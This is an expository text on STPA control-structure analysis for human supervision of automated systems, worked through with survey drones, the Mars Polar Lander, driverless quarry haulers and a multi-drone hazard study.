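# Control-structure analysis for human supervision of autonomous systems

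## Human supervisors, autonomous systems and safety as a control problem

Control-structure analysis examines whether the people and machines in charge of an automated system can keep it safe. An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, with commands going down and information coming back up, and asks how that control could become unsafe. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, trains, power plants and medical pumps. The best-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote a handbook for it.

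The method is especially useful where a person oversees machines that mostly run themselves. For example, an operator might supervise four survey drones from a screen. Planning software proposes a route for each drone, and once she approves it, the drone flies the route on its own, correcting for wind and sending back its position. When bad weather comes in, the software proposes a detour for drone 3. It planned the detour using a position for drone 2 that is forty seconds old, and her screen shows the same old position, so the detour appears to pass well clear of drone 2. She approves it, and the two drones are now converging.

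Nothing in this system has broken. The radio link is slow but within its specification, the software computed a correct route from the data it had, and the operator followed her procedure.

### The control loop

Control-structure analysis describes the drone scene as a set of control loops. A controller is a person or machine that issues commands, called control actions, to keep a process within limits. Feedback is the information that comes back from the process. The process model links feedback to control actions and consists of what the controller currently takes to be true about the process. In a person this is the mental model; in software it may be only a few stored values. Leveson and Thomas add a control algorithm, the rule for choosing a command based on the process model. For a human controller, this rule is a mixture of written procedure and judgement.

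Problems tend to start when the process model no longer matches the process. A driver who believes the car is in Park when it is in Reverse will do something that is reasonable given that belief but dangerous. Similarly, the drone operator's click was the right command for drone 2's earlier position, but the drone had since moved.

Missing feedback can do the same damage as wrong feedback. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although they were the same parts as in the real aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, its nose dips a little. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to, and the pedals broke. Programming the dip into the simulator was a better response than buying tougher pedals or blaming the pilots.

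Loops also stack. Each drone's autopilot controls its motors, the operator controls the autopilots, and a manager controls the operator by deciding, say, how many drones she gets. (How to draw all this is the subject of the next section.)

### Manual and supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, spent decades working out how the operator's job differs from a pilot's. In manual control, the person works inside a fast loop, where she sees an error, moves the stick, sees the result and moves it again. In supervisory control, a computer closes that loop through its own sensors and motors, while the person sets goals, watches, and makes occasional adjustments. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report on a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare this to managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into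 detailed actions and send back summaries.

The comparison has a limitation, which they acknowledge. In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer reacts to new information on its own, under a blanket authorization from the supervisor. In a looser sense, the computer only turns raw data into a display, or a broad command into detailed ones, and does not react to what happens next. The supervisor sees and acts through the computer in both cases, so she may not know which kind she has. The drone operator's stale approval is a nuisance if drone 3 can avoid traffic by itself, but it could cause a collision if the drone can't.

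Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat quickly, an intervention leads to new instructions more slowly, and lessons reach planning only after a long delay. In *Automation*, a short undated essay, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. That seems right, because an operator who sees one of her four drones stop in mid-air has to work out why before she can respond sensibly, while the other three keep flying.

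Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and time. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system at once, and might not be able to weigh everything relevant to a decision even if it were all in front of her. Putting more on the screen can therefore make her job harder. They conjecture that workload rises with the number of translations an operator has to do in her head, such as from a signal to its meaning or from a rule to an action. An operator who distrusts the automation also has more work, because she spends extra time checking its low-level functions, whether or not the distrust is deserved. Supervising four drones may therefore be easy for one operator and hard for another.

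Authority is the power to issue a command, or to veto or override one, as the system's design grants it. It is separate from rank and legal responsibility, and the person at the top of the organization chart does not always have final authority. Leveson and Thomas describe a case involving thrust reversers, which slow an airliner after touchdown. Because reversers are dangerous in the air, software keeps them locked until sensors indicate that the wheels are on the ground. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed locked. The pilots expected them to open as they always had, and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. The pilots were in command of the aircraft, but the software had the authority to block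 the reversers, and they did not know it was doing so.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's general account of cases like this is the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Control can be inadequate because, for example, a part breaks, a requirement is missing, feedback arrives late, or two controllers give conflicting orders. Safety then consists in enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves. One such constraint is that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. Inspecting a single aircraft cannot establish that this constraint holds, because distance is a relation between aircraft. Leveson and Thomas call such properties emergent, and air traffic control exists largely to maintain this separation.

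The best-known example in their handbook is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reconstructed the likely sequence in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander had to cut its descent engines when it touched the ground, and each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect the contact. The legs unfolded much earlier, while the craft was still on its parachute, and tests showed that the unfolding produced a false touchdown signal. The software stored any signal that lasted for two readings in a row. It began to act on touchdown signals at 40 metres above the surface, and because it had already stored a false one, it would have shut the engines down at once.

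At that point the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a free fall from 40 metres it would hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or roughly 22 metres per second. It was designed to land at 2.4 metres per second.

In control-loop terms, the software was the controller, engine shutdown was the control action, and the leg sensors supplied the feedback. The process model contained the value "landed" while the craft was 40 metres up.

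Now try to find this accident with the usual reliability arithmetic. The analyst splits the system into parts, estimates the probability p that each part fails, and combines the results. If any single failure is fatal and failures are independent, the probability of loss is

P(loss) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which for small numbers is close to the plain sum of the p's. Suppose every part of the lander is perfect, so that every p is zero. The formula then gives a probability of loss of zero, and the lander still crashes. JPL found that most of the false signals lasted long enough for the software to accept them. If each leg has at least an even chance of producing one, and the legs are independent, then the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − (½)³ or more, which is at least 7 in 8. Better sensors of the same type would not have lowered it, and each extra leg raised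 it.

Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to the calculation's assumptions that parts act independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback between them. Software also has no natural failure rate to put into the formula, because it does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs. Even with hardware, the independence assumption can be badly wrong. In one aircraft, a battery malfunction cut power to the system meant to clear the battery's smoke from the cabin area. Multiplying the probability of a battery fault by the probability of a smoke-clearing fault gives a tiny number, which is wrong because the first fault caused the second.

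The Mars example is less clear-cut than the handbook's version. The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's review board could not exclude other causes and rated six more as plausible, though it had little doubt about this one. The sources also differ on whether the software worked as specified. Leveson and Thomas say that the software requirements omitted the false signals, and NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) agrees that no software requirement existed to clear them. JPL's board faulted the implementation. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, partly reconciles these accounts. It says that engineers understood the false signal and required the software to ignore such events, but that the requirement did not describe this one specifically. On this account, the right intention existed in the project but did not fully reach the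 code, which fits STAMP well enough.

The handbook's claim that breaking a system into parts cannot identify causes of this type fits this case less well. Before the landing, a team of more than fifty JPL experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a loss back to the combinations of events that could produce it. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied the team. According to NASA, the engineers had run the system test with wrongly wired touchdown sensors and never repeated it with the wiring corrected. The older method therefore did find the cause, but people accepted a wrong answer about it. An STPA analyst would probably have pressed harder on what exactly could make the software register a landing, but the spacecraft would still have been lost if the analyst had accepted the same assurances.

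### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Companies and governments often answer worries about automated systems by promising a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase conflates two different arrangements. In an information loop, a person is told what is going on but isn't expected to do anything about it, as when someone keeps a friend in the loop. In an engineer's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to motors, so a person in the loop can change what happens. A person "on the loop" can usually intervene but doesn't have to.

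The vagueness of the loop metaphor may affect people's legal rights. Wilson and colleagues read European data protection law as granting certain rights only when a decision rests solely on automated processing, so adding even a nominal human may remove those rights. Meaningful human involvement does not guarantee a better decision either. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. They advise using the loop metaphor far more sparingly, because most deployed decision software has no return path.

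They do not discuss control structures, but drawing one is a good way to act on their complaint. Suppose the drone company advertises a human in the loop. That phrase could describe any of three designs, which would look different in the drawing. If the operator can only watch a map, an arrow goes up to her and none comes down. Leveson and Thomas mention this flaw, feedback that goes to somebody who cannot use it, among those that can become obvious once the diagram is drawn. If the drones fly unless she stops them, the downward arrow is labelled "abort". If no drone moves until she clicks, it is labelled "approve route".

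An arrow in the diagram means only that the designers provided a way to send that command. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone will obey it, or that the operator will always send it when she should. The arrow also looks the same whether she has ten minutes or ten seconds to consider a route, and whether she reads the proposals or has approved the last two hundred without reading them. A company could therefore humanwash with a diagram, by drawing an arrow for a command that nobody has time to send.

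### The four steps of STPA

Drawing the control structure is the second of four steps in STPA. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed drone, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as two drones flying too close together. After drawing the control structure, the analyst asks in what circumstances each control action could lead to a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen and why a safe command might fail to take effect.

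Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, applies these questions in the same form to human operators and software, which is a large part of the method's appeal for studying supervision. But STPA has no step for measuring workload or sorting controllers by the difficulty of their jobs, so an analyst who wants to know whether four drones are too many for one person has to get the answer from other research.

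## Drawing the control structure

The first two steps of STPA produce a short list of states to prevent and a drawing of who controls what. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance published by the University of York, Baumgart and Punnekkat apply these steps to a quarry where Volvo Construction Equipment ran driverless haulers as a research project. The example is useful partly because their simplified version has gaps that the procedure ought to catch.

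The haulers carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one. People drive the wheel loader and the excavator that fill the haulers. A server called Fleet Control manages the traffic and sends each hauler its missions over a wireless network. When a person has to drive a hauler directly, for example to start it in the morning or take it away for repair, a remote operator asks Fleet Control for the hauler and then drives it. A site operator monitors the whole quarry from a control room. The longer study, *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, describes a fleet of eight haulers.

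### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is harm to something that a stakeholder values. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each answer into a loss. For the quarry, Baumgart and Punnekkat list two losses: injury or death, and damage to equipment. The owner would probably want to add lost production. If it isn't counted, the best possible design is to keep the haulers parked.

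A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, a hauler passing a metre from a pedestrian is a hazard, even if it doesn't hurt her, because it would have hit her if she had stepped forward. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. A moving hauler can kill someone, but moving isn't a hazard because haulers have to move to do their job. Causes don't belong on the list of hazards, because an analyst who writes "brake failure" has assumed how the accident happens and will probably overlook cases in which the brakes work.

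The quarry analysis has four hazards: a hauler does not keep a safe distance from people, a hauler enters a dangerous area, people near a hauler could get squeezed, and the machinery can't slow down or stop well enough. The squeezing hazard mostly repeats the first, since a hauler that stays away from people can't squeeze them. Poor stopping is a reason a hauler might get too close, and Leveson and Thomas would make it a sub-hazard, as they do in their aviation example, where insufficient deceleration falls under coming too close to other objects on the ground. No hazard on the list clearly covers a hauler driving into another hauler, which is one of the most obvious ways to damage equipment. Leveson and Thomas recommend noting beside each hazard the losses it can lead to, which would probably have exposed this gap.

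A tidier list would be:

- A hauler comes too close to a person.
- A hauler comes too close to another machine or an obstacle.
- A hauler enters an area that is closed to it.

Leveson and Thomas advise combining hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because it is hard to see what is missing from a long list.

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "haulers must keep a minimum distance from people." There should also be constraints for when this one is violated. If a hauler does come too close to a person, the system must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither constraint includes a solution. Writing down "fit every hauler with a laser scanner" at this stage could end the search for a better solution, such as keeping people out of the area.

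### From responsibilities to feedback

In the second step, the analyst first lists the controllers and assigns each one responsibilities for enforcing the constraints. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what command the controller needs, what information it needs to choose that command, and what feedback would supply that information. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. The computer can determine this from the wheel speeds.

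For a single hauler, HX 01, Baumgart and Punnekkat describe these messages:

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Fleet Control | Request control of HX 01; give control back |
| Fleet Control | Remote operator | Grant or reject the request |
| Fleet Control | HX 01 | Missions; "approve checkout", which switches HX 01 to remote control; "take control back", which returns it to Fleet Control |
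| Remote operator | HX 01 | Driving commands |
| Fleet Control | Site server in the control room | Status of the active haulers |

No row in the table starts at the hauler, so when Fleet Control tells HX 01 to change modes, no message confirms that it did. The table also gives the site operator no commands, so she can watch a hauler drive towards a group of workers but has no way to stop it. In a real quarry she presumably has a radio or a stop button. If so, it belongs in the drawing, because an analyst can only examine the commands that are drawn.

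Following the procedure through would give something like the table below, which goes well beyond the published case.

| Controller | Responsibility | Commands | What it must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Control | Keep automatic haulers apart and out of closed areas; make sure each hauler has exactly one controller | Missions, stop, approve checkout, take control back | Where each hauler is and who controls it now | Position and current mode from each hauler |
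| Remote operator | Keep the hauler he is driving away from people and machines | Drive, stop | What is around the hauler, and whether it is under his control | Direct view or camera; a mode light on the remote control |
| Site operator | Stop haulers when she sees a danger that Fleet Control has missed | Stop one hauler, stop all of them | Where haulers and people are, and which haulers have stopped | Live map; confirmation of each stop |

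Baumgart and colleagues examined the effect of the missing mode feedback by simulating the hauler, the remote control and Fleet Control as connected Petri nets, which are diagrams of possible states with markers that move from state to state as events occur. In one run, HX 01 had markers in both "automatic" and "remote", and the simulation locked up. A real hauler can't be in both modes, but they traced the result to a sequence of events that could happen. The remote operator hands HX 01 back by mistake and immediately asks for it again, but Fleet Control has already sent the order to switch to automatic. If messages are slow, the hauler can end up in the wrong mode.

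Baumgart and colleagues conclude that STPA misses problems like this because the diagram leaves out the states of the systems in it. That is only partly fair. Those states belong in the process models, and anyone who had filled in "who controls it now" for Fleet Control would have noticed that the hauler never reports it. Their own remedies include feedback loops for critical messages. But they are right that a drawing with every arrow in place doesn't show what happens when two messages cross, and Leveson and Thomas themselves say that a control structure is not a simulation. Where controllers hand a machine back and forth, it seems worth running a simulation as well, although Baumgart and colleagues had trouble showing that their own nets were correct, even with one hauler and two modes.

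### Height and arrows

A box's vertical position shows its authority. Each controller has authority over whatever is directly below it and answers to whatever is directly above. Most controllers in the middle do both. For example, the remote operator controls HX 01, and Fleet Control decides whether he gets control of it.

That puts a person below a server, which may look wrong. But Fleet Control can refuse him, and he can't overrule it. Baumgart and Punnekkat treat "request control" as a command and analyse it like the others. Leveson and Thomas would probably call it feedback, because being able to trigger a response is not the same as control. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to react, but the pilot still doesn't manage the airspace. They add that mixing up the two rarely changes the results, since a late or missing message comes up in the fourth step if it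 didn't in the third. The placement is still useful to whoever designs the quarry, because it shows them that software can keep a person away from a machine. They may want that on an ordinary morning and not in an emergency. (Who should have the last word is a matter for the later section on authority.)

The site operator belongs off to one side of the drawing until somebody gives her commands to issue. She has the best view of the quarry and probably the most senior job of the three, but without commands she has no authority in the drawing.

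Commands in the diagram can skip levels, and two controllers can share a process, as Fleet Control and the remote operator share HX 01. But the layout works less well when a person and a machine act on the same thing at the same time. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, give the example of lane-keeping assistance, where the driver and the car both steer. The driver is then partly a supervisor and partly a low-level controller, and they argue that the diagram has to model the driver differently.

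The arrows represent information rather than physical connections. The remote operator's driving commands may pass through a joystick, a radio and a receiver, but the first drawing shows them as a single arrow. The analyst considers the wireless network in step four, when asking why a command might not arrive. Leaving it out until then also lets a team start before anyone has chosen a radio.

A control structure usually leaves out physical relationships such as how close two things are. This matters in the quarry because two of the three hazards listed above are about distance. The drawing doesn't show that the haul road passes the canteen, so an analyst also needs a site map. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, includes sketches of the route and its traffic situations in the first step.

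### Where to set the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but can't change the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the environment. In the quarry, the haulers and Fleet Control are clearly inside the boundary, and the weather is outside.

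The loader and the excavator are harder to place because people drive them, but Volvo can design how they work with the haulers. None of the messages in the published case involves either driver. That is reasonable for an analysis of remote control, but it would be a serious omission in an analysis of loading, because the loader driver works next to haulers all day. A drawing that includes the loader driver must show who tells a full hauler that it can leave, and whether the driver can stop it.

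Berger's guide suggests ways to keep a first analysis small. An analyst can leave out maintenance and restarts or study them separately, reduce the number of vehicles and pedestrians, or consider only certain conditions, such as daylight or heavy rain. Remote control of HX 01 is mainly for starting haulers and taking them to repair, so an analyst who left out restarts and maintenance and never came back to them would not have found the problem with the crossed messages. Berger warns that cutting a case out of its surroundings can make the analysis invalid, and advises agreeing on the boundary with a system expert and recording it.

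Berger's example shows why it matters to write assumptions down. An autonomous machine carries goods around an industrial area at 20 to 30 km/h, with a combined weight of about 30 tonnes. The analysis assumes that the machine's sensors, motion control and stop functions work correctly. This assumption keeps the work manageable, but a reader who missed it could take the analysis as evidence that the machine can stop.

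### How much detail to include

The usual advice is to start with a very simple diagram, with as little as one controller, one command and one process, and then add detail. Leveson and Thomas begin with a "flight crew" rather than three pilots, and with "climb" rather than every lever in the cockpit.

Their brake example shows what an extra level of detail adds. The first drawing has the crew above a few subsystems, including the wheel brakes and reverse thrust. The next one adds the brake computer, and the crew now has a new responsibility, which is to monitor the computer and disable it if it malfunctions. For that they need feedback about its faults. An analyst couldn't have identified this need from the first drawing, because the computer wasn't in it. A further drawing splits the computer into one controller for automatic braking and another for the hydraulics, so an analyst can start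 to examine how the two interact.

In the MIT master's thesis *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, Cabosky (2020) tried this approach on a driver-assistance feature for highway traffic proposed by the company Zenuity. The feature is at SAE Level 2, meaning the car steers and manages its speed while the driver has to keep watching the road. Cabosky analysed it at three levels of detail, concentrating on the interface between the driver and the feature, and refined the control structure, the unsafe control actions and the scenarios along the way. Every level produced significant insights for the design, including the most abstract one, so a team can learn something useful before the detailed drawings exist. The thesis covers only one feature, and its supervisor, Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook, so it is better treated as a demonstration than as an independent test.

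In the quarry, the most abstract drawing might have one box for the staff and one for the haulers, which is enough to ask whether someone in the control room can stop a hauler. The next level might separate Fleet Control, the remote operator and the site operator, which shows the handover problem. A third might show the obstacle detection and brakes inside the hauler. This detail could matter a lot, because the hauler's own sensors may be the only source of information about a person on foot.

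An analyst can always add more detail to a control structure. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) recommends starting with broad loss scenarios, looking for a solution, and adding detail only where there isn't one. The same rule seems sensible for drawings. If the quarry can fence people out of the haul road, the analyst doesn't need a detailed model of how a hauler detects pedestrians there, but would need to ask who controls the gate.

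### Managers and regulators

The analyst also chooses how far up the drawing extends. STPA counts a manager setting priorities and an airline writing procedures as control, and *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes layers that can reach up to manufacturing, management and regulation.

The boundary rule helps here too, as long as the analyst asks who will act on the results. Volvo can treat the regulator mostly as part of the environment because it can't change the mining regulations, but a government agency that commissions the same analysis can change the regulator. In 2023, Leveson, Thomas and two colleagues at MIT reported to the US Food and Drug Administration on how laboratories exchange diagnostic data. They drew the control structure from interviews with fifty people from agencies, laboratories, healthcare organizations and industry,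 and found that oversight was split between agencies, with gaps nobody was responsible for. A 2025 MIT report on health software at the Department of Veterans Affairs found feedback that arrived late or went unused, and clinical rules without an owner. A drawing of one doctor and one screen would not have shown these problems. But fifty interviews take a lot of work, and most teams studying a single machine won't do them.

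A box for the site manager is probably worth adding to the quarry diagram, because the manager decides how many haulers run and how many people watch them. Suppose the site operator gets a stop button, and the manager's only feedback is tonnes of rock per day. Each time the operator presses the button, the manager sees lower output but not any accident the stop prevented, so the operator may soon press it less often.

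### Common errors

Vague labels are the easiest mistake to fix. Leveson and Thomas advise against arrows labeled only "command" or "status", and the quarry's "Info Status" is one of these. "Which haulers are active and who controls each" would be better because it shows whether the site operator finds out about a handover. Labels that name hardware, such as "button" or "data bus", also leave out what the message is.

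A command with no feedback, such as "approve checkout", appears as a downward arrow with no arrow coming back. Sometimes the return arrow is missing because the controller gets its feedback indirectly, by acting on one process and seeing the effect in another. Fleet Control, for example, might be able to infer a hauler's mode from the way it moves. The analyst should then add the indirect route to the drawing, so that others can judge whether it is fast and reliable enough.

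A diagram can correctly show arrows from two controllers to the same box, but somebody has to decide what happens when the controllers disagree. Wataru Suzuki's 2025 MIT thesis on semi-automatic trains for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen includes a case where spoken instructions conflict with signals. The driver hesitates and responds late, even though all the equipment works.

A supervisor with a responsibility but no command is harder to spot, because the list of responsibilities looks complete. The signs are verbs like "monitor", "oversee" and "ensure" beside a box with no arrow going down. The site operator, for example, monitors the quarry but can't do anything to it. The designers can give her a command and the feedback to use it well, or give the responsibility to someone who has a command. Adding "the site operator must remain vigilant" to a procedure leaves her with the responsibility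 and still no command.

The arrows don't show the assumption that controllers are always obeyed. To find it, the analyst has to check in the process models how each controller learns that its command worked. If the controller knows only that it sent the command, the drawing depends on that assumption. In the simulation by Baumgart and colleagues, Fleet Control records HX 01 as its own as soon as the remote operator hands it back, before the hauler has switched modes. Requiring strict obedience would be the wrong fix because some commands should be ignored. If Fleet Control orders a hauler to move off while someone is standing in front of it, the hauler should stay where it is and report why.

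## Finding the supervisor's unsafe commands and their causes

In the third step of STPA, the analyst asks when each command in the control structure would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas call a command an unsafe control action if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context matters because almost no command is dangerous in itself, and engineers would leave any such command out of the design. For example, approving a detour is routine when the airspace is clear but can cause a collision when another drone is in the way.

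A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the operator with four survey drones, they might look like this:

- She does not give a command when it is needed. Drone 3 is heading for drone 2, and she doesn't abort its flight.
- She gives a command that does harm. She approves a detour that crosses drone 2's path.
- She gives a useful command at the wrong time or in the wrong order. She approves a detour around a storm when drone 3 is already in it.
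- She stops a command too soon or keeps it up too long. She holds down a "hover" button and lets go before drone 2 has passed.

Only a command with a duration can be stopped too soon. If hovering has separate start and stop buttons, the analyst identifies the same problem as a stop command given too early. Commands that include a number need extra care, because the supervisor can be right to order a climb but specify too few metres.

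Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses them unchanged. The proof covers only the categories, so the analyst still has to identify the contexts and can easily miss one (the section on coupling and number of situations covers how to count them).

### Writing an unsafe control action down

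A complete entry has five parts: the controller, which of the four ways applies, the command, the context and the hazard. "The operator approves the detour for drone 3 when it crosses drone 2's path [drones too close together]" has all five.

People often put the consequence where the context should be, as in "the operator approves a detour, resulting in a collision". A designer can't tell from this which approvals to prevent. It is also a mistake to include what the operator believed, as in "approves the detour when she wrongly thinks drone 2 is clear". The drones converge whatever she thinks, and her belief is only one possible cause of the approval. An analyst who includes it won't look for cases in which she knew where drone 2 was but clicked on the wrong row.

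An unsafe control action stays on the list even when there is a safeguard against it. If an airliner's automatic brakes do nothing after landing, pilots can brake by hand, but Leveson and Thomas still list the missing brake command because the backup may fail or be inadequate. Likewise, approving a converging route is an unsafe control action even if the drones can dodge each other.

The analyst then inverts each entry to get a constraint on the controller. For software, the constraint is close to a usable requirement, such as "the brake computer must brake within so many seconds of touchdown," but it is much less useful for a person. "The operator must approve detours before the storm arrives" is no better than telling the quarry's site operator to remain vigilant. To address late approvals, a designer has to know why the operator would be late.

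### One operator and a fleet controller

In the US Army-funded study *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) worked through this problem for a system much like the survey drones. In this system, an operator sets the goals and limits of a mission, software called the fleet controller turns them into plans ("courses of action") for several drones, and the operator approves or denies each plan.

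The control structure has three layers:

| Controller | Responsibilities | Commands it sends down | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State what the mission is for; make sure the system's actions fit the mission | Mission intent; approve or deny a plan | Proposed plans; health and status of the fleet |
| Fleet controller | Monitor the operator's inputs, the drones and the surroundings; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans | Mission tasks | Health and status of each drone |
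| Flight controller on each drone | Fly the drone, run its mission equipment and carry out its tasks | Control of flight, propulsion and mission equipment | Status of the drone's subsystems |

The operator needs a mental model of the fleet controller as well as of the drones and the mission. In this drawing, everything she learns about the drones comes through the fleet controller, so if it has an old position for drone 2, she has nothing to check it against. The published drawing also has no arrow for commands straight from her to a drone, although Johnson and colleagues warn in their introduction that operators may have to override the automation and take over low-level control, which could overload them.

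The losses are a failed mission, death or disabling injury, and damage to equipment. The paper lists three hazards: drones don't complete the mission, a drone's structure fails, and drones fly too close together or too far apart. The paper links structural failure only to equipment damage, which looks like an oversight, because a drone that breaks up in the air can fall on someone.

For the command "approve", the published examples are:

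| Way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not approve a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives |
| Given | The operator approves a plan that does not meet them |
| Wrong time | The operator approves too late, when the plan will no longer meet them |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because an approval is a single act |

Johnson and colleagues say there may be more entries of each type, and approving too early is an obvious candidate. The "not applicable" entry is also questionable, because although a click has no duration, an approval stays in force until the drones have carried it out. Leveson and Thomas discuss a similar case, in which a flight crew switches off the brake computer, and they cover "off for too long" by examining the command that switches it back on. The matching command here would be "withdraw approval", but the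 drawing doesn't include it, so the table has no natural place for a stale approval.

### Tracing a late approval to its causes

In the fourth step, the analyst starts from an unsafe command and works backward around the control loop to find its cause. The controller may have broken down, its rule for choosing commands may be bad, another controller may have given it a bad order, or its process model may be wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analyst has to keep working backward to find how the feedback led to the error.

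Leveson and Thomas give the example of an airliner whose brake computer does not brake after landing. The computer's process model contains the value "stopped" while the aircraft is still rolling, because wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment when the anti-skid system is working. The sensor measures the wheels correctly. In another of their scenarios, the crew sees a warning that the brake computer is faulty but leaves the computer on, because the procedures never told them to switch it off.

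The analyst then looks at how safe commands can fail, either on their way to the process or in the process itself. The brakes may get the signal late, or they may work correctly on a runway so wet that the wheels slide. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could cause the same problem, for instance by sending the drone operator false position data.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list causes one by one, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", without connecting them in a scenario. In the example of the two converging survey drones, the slow radio link would have done no harm if the planner had allowed for drone 2's movement. An analyst who considered the link and the planner separately could have dismissed both as causes.

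Johnson and colleagues describe three scenarios behind the late approval.

In one scenario, the operator doesn't know that a plan has become urgent. The plan could wait when the fleet controller sent it, but then the mission or the surroundings changed, and the design includes no alert for this.

In another, the fleet controller revises its plan so often that the operator can't finish checking one version before the next arrives, so she keeps reviewing and never gets to a decision. The paper puts no numbers on this, but a simple model gives an idea of how quickly it gets worse. Suppose that she needs R seconds to review a plan, that new versions arrive at random every T seconds on average, and that she starts again each time. The chance that a version survives her review is e^(−R/T), and on average she completes a review after

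T × (e^(R/T) − 1) seconds.

If the supervisor needs 20 seconds and a new version comes every 60 seconds on average, she finishes after about 24 seconds. With a new version every 15 seconds she needs about 42 seconds, and with one every 5 seconds she needs about four and a half minutes. If versions arrive at regular intervals of less than 20 seconds, she never finishes.

A real operator would probably start approving plans without reading them properly, so the unsafe command would change from a late approval to the approval of a bad plan. Freezing the plan while she reads it would let her finish, but the frozen plan could go out of date. It would be worth repeating the analysis after adding the freeze, as Johnson and colleagues advise for every design change, since a fix can introduce new hazards.

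In the remaining scenario, the plan stops fitting the mission between approval and execution. The paper gives several possible reasons:

- The operator can approve plans long in advance.
- Interference or a fault delays the message to the drones.
- The operator can't change a plan after approving it.
- The fleet controller has produced a plan that was never feasible.
- Nothing checks whether an approved plan is still valid.

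In most of these cases the operator wasn't late. A plan approved hours ahead is an early approval, and a delayed message is a good command that didn't get through in time. The paper allows a scenario to belong to more than one unsafe control action, but where it is listed can affect what designers do. A team that finds these scenarios under "approves too late" might try to speed the operator up, which would lengthen the gap between approval and execution and make a stale plan more likely.

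A newer procedure makes such mix-ups less likely. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, an MIT thesis, takes it from Thomas's 2024 guide to the fourth step. The analyst writes exactly four broad scenarios for each unsafe control action, and only then looks for detailed causes. For the late approval, they could be:

| What goes wrong | Late approval of a drone plan |
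|---|---|
| The controller gets correct information and still gives the unsafe command | The screen shows the deadline, but the operator is busy reviewing newer versions |
| The controller gets wrong or incomplete information | The plan has become urgent, and the screen doesn't show it |
| The controller gives a safe command, but the process receives an unsafe one | The operator approves in time, and the message arrives late |
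| The process receives a safe command but behaves unsafely | The fleet controller gets the approval in time but sends out the tasks after the plan has expired |

Each row needs a different remedy. A better display helps an operator who can't see the deadline, but it does little for one who sees it and has no time to act.

### What the drone study produced

The whole analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. One recommendation is that the system must alert the operator when a plan becomes urgent. Its open questions are how to alert her and how urgent and non-urgent plans should differ on the screen. Another recommendation is that constant replanning must never leave the operator unable to give an input. Its questions are mostly about when advance approval is acceptable and which controller must make sure that an approved plan is still appropriate.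 None of them covers how often the fleet controller may revise a plan, although the answer would decide whether the endless review can happen.

The analysis raised almost as many questions as recommendations, and for an early design the questions are probably more useful. Somebody has to decide who checks an old approval, for example, and that is much easier to do before the software is written. Johnson's (2021) MIT thesis on the same problem, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, sets out the analysis at greater length. Johnson argues that earlier hazard analyses of such systems mostly used traditional techniques, which can't cope with the systems' complexity and give no recommendations at the early stages of development.

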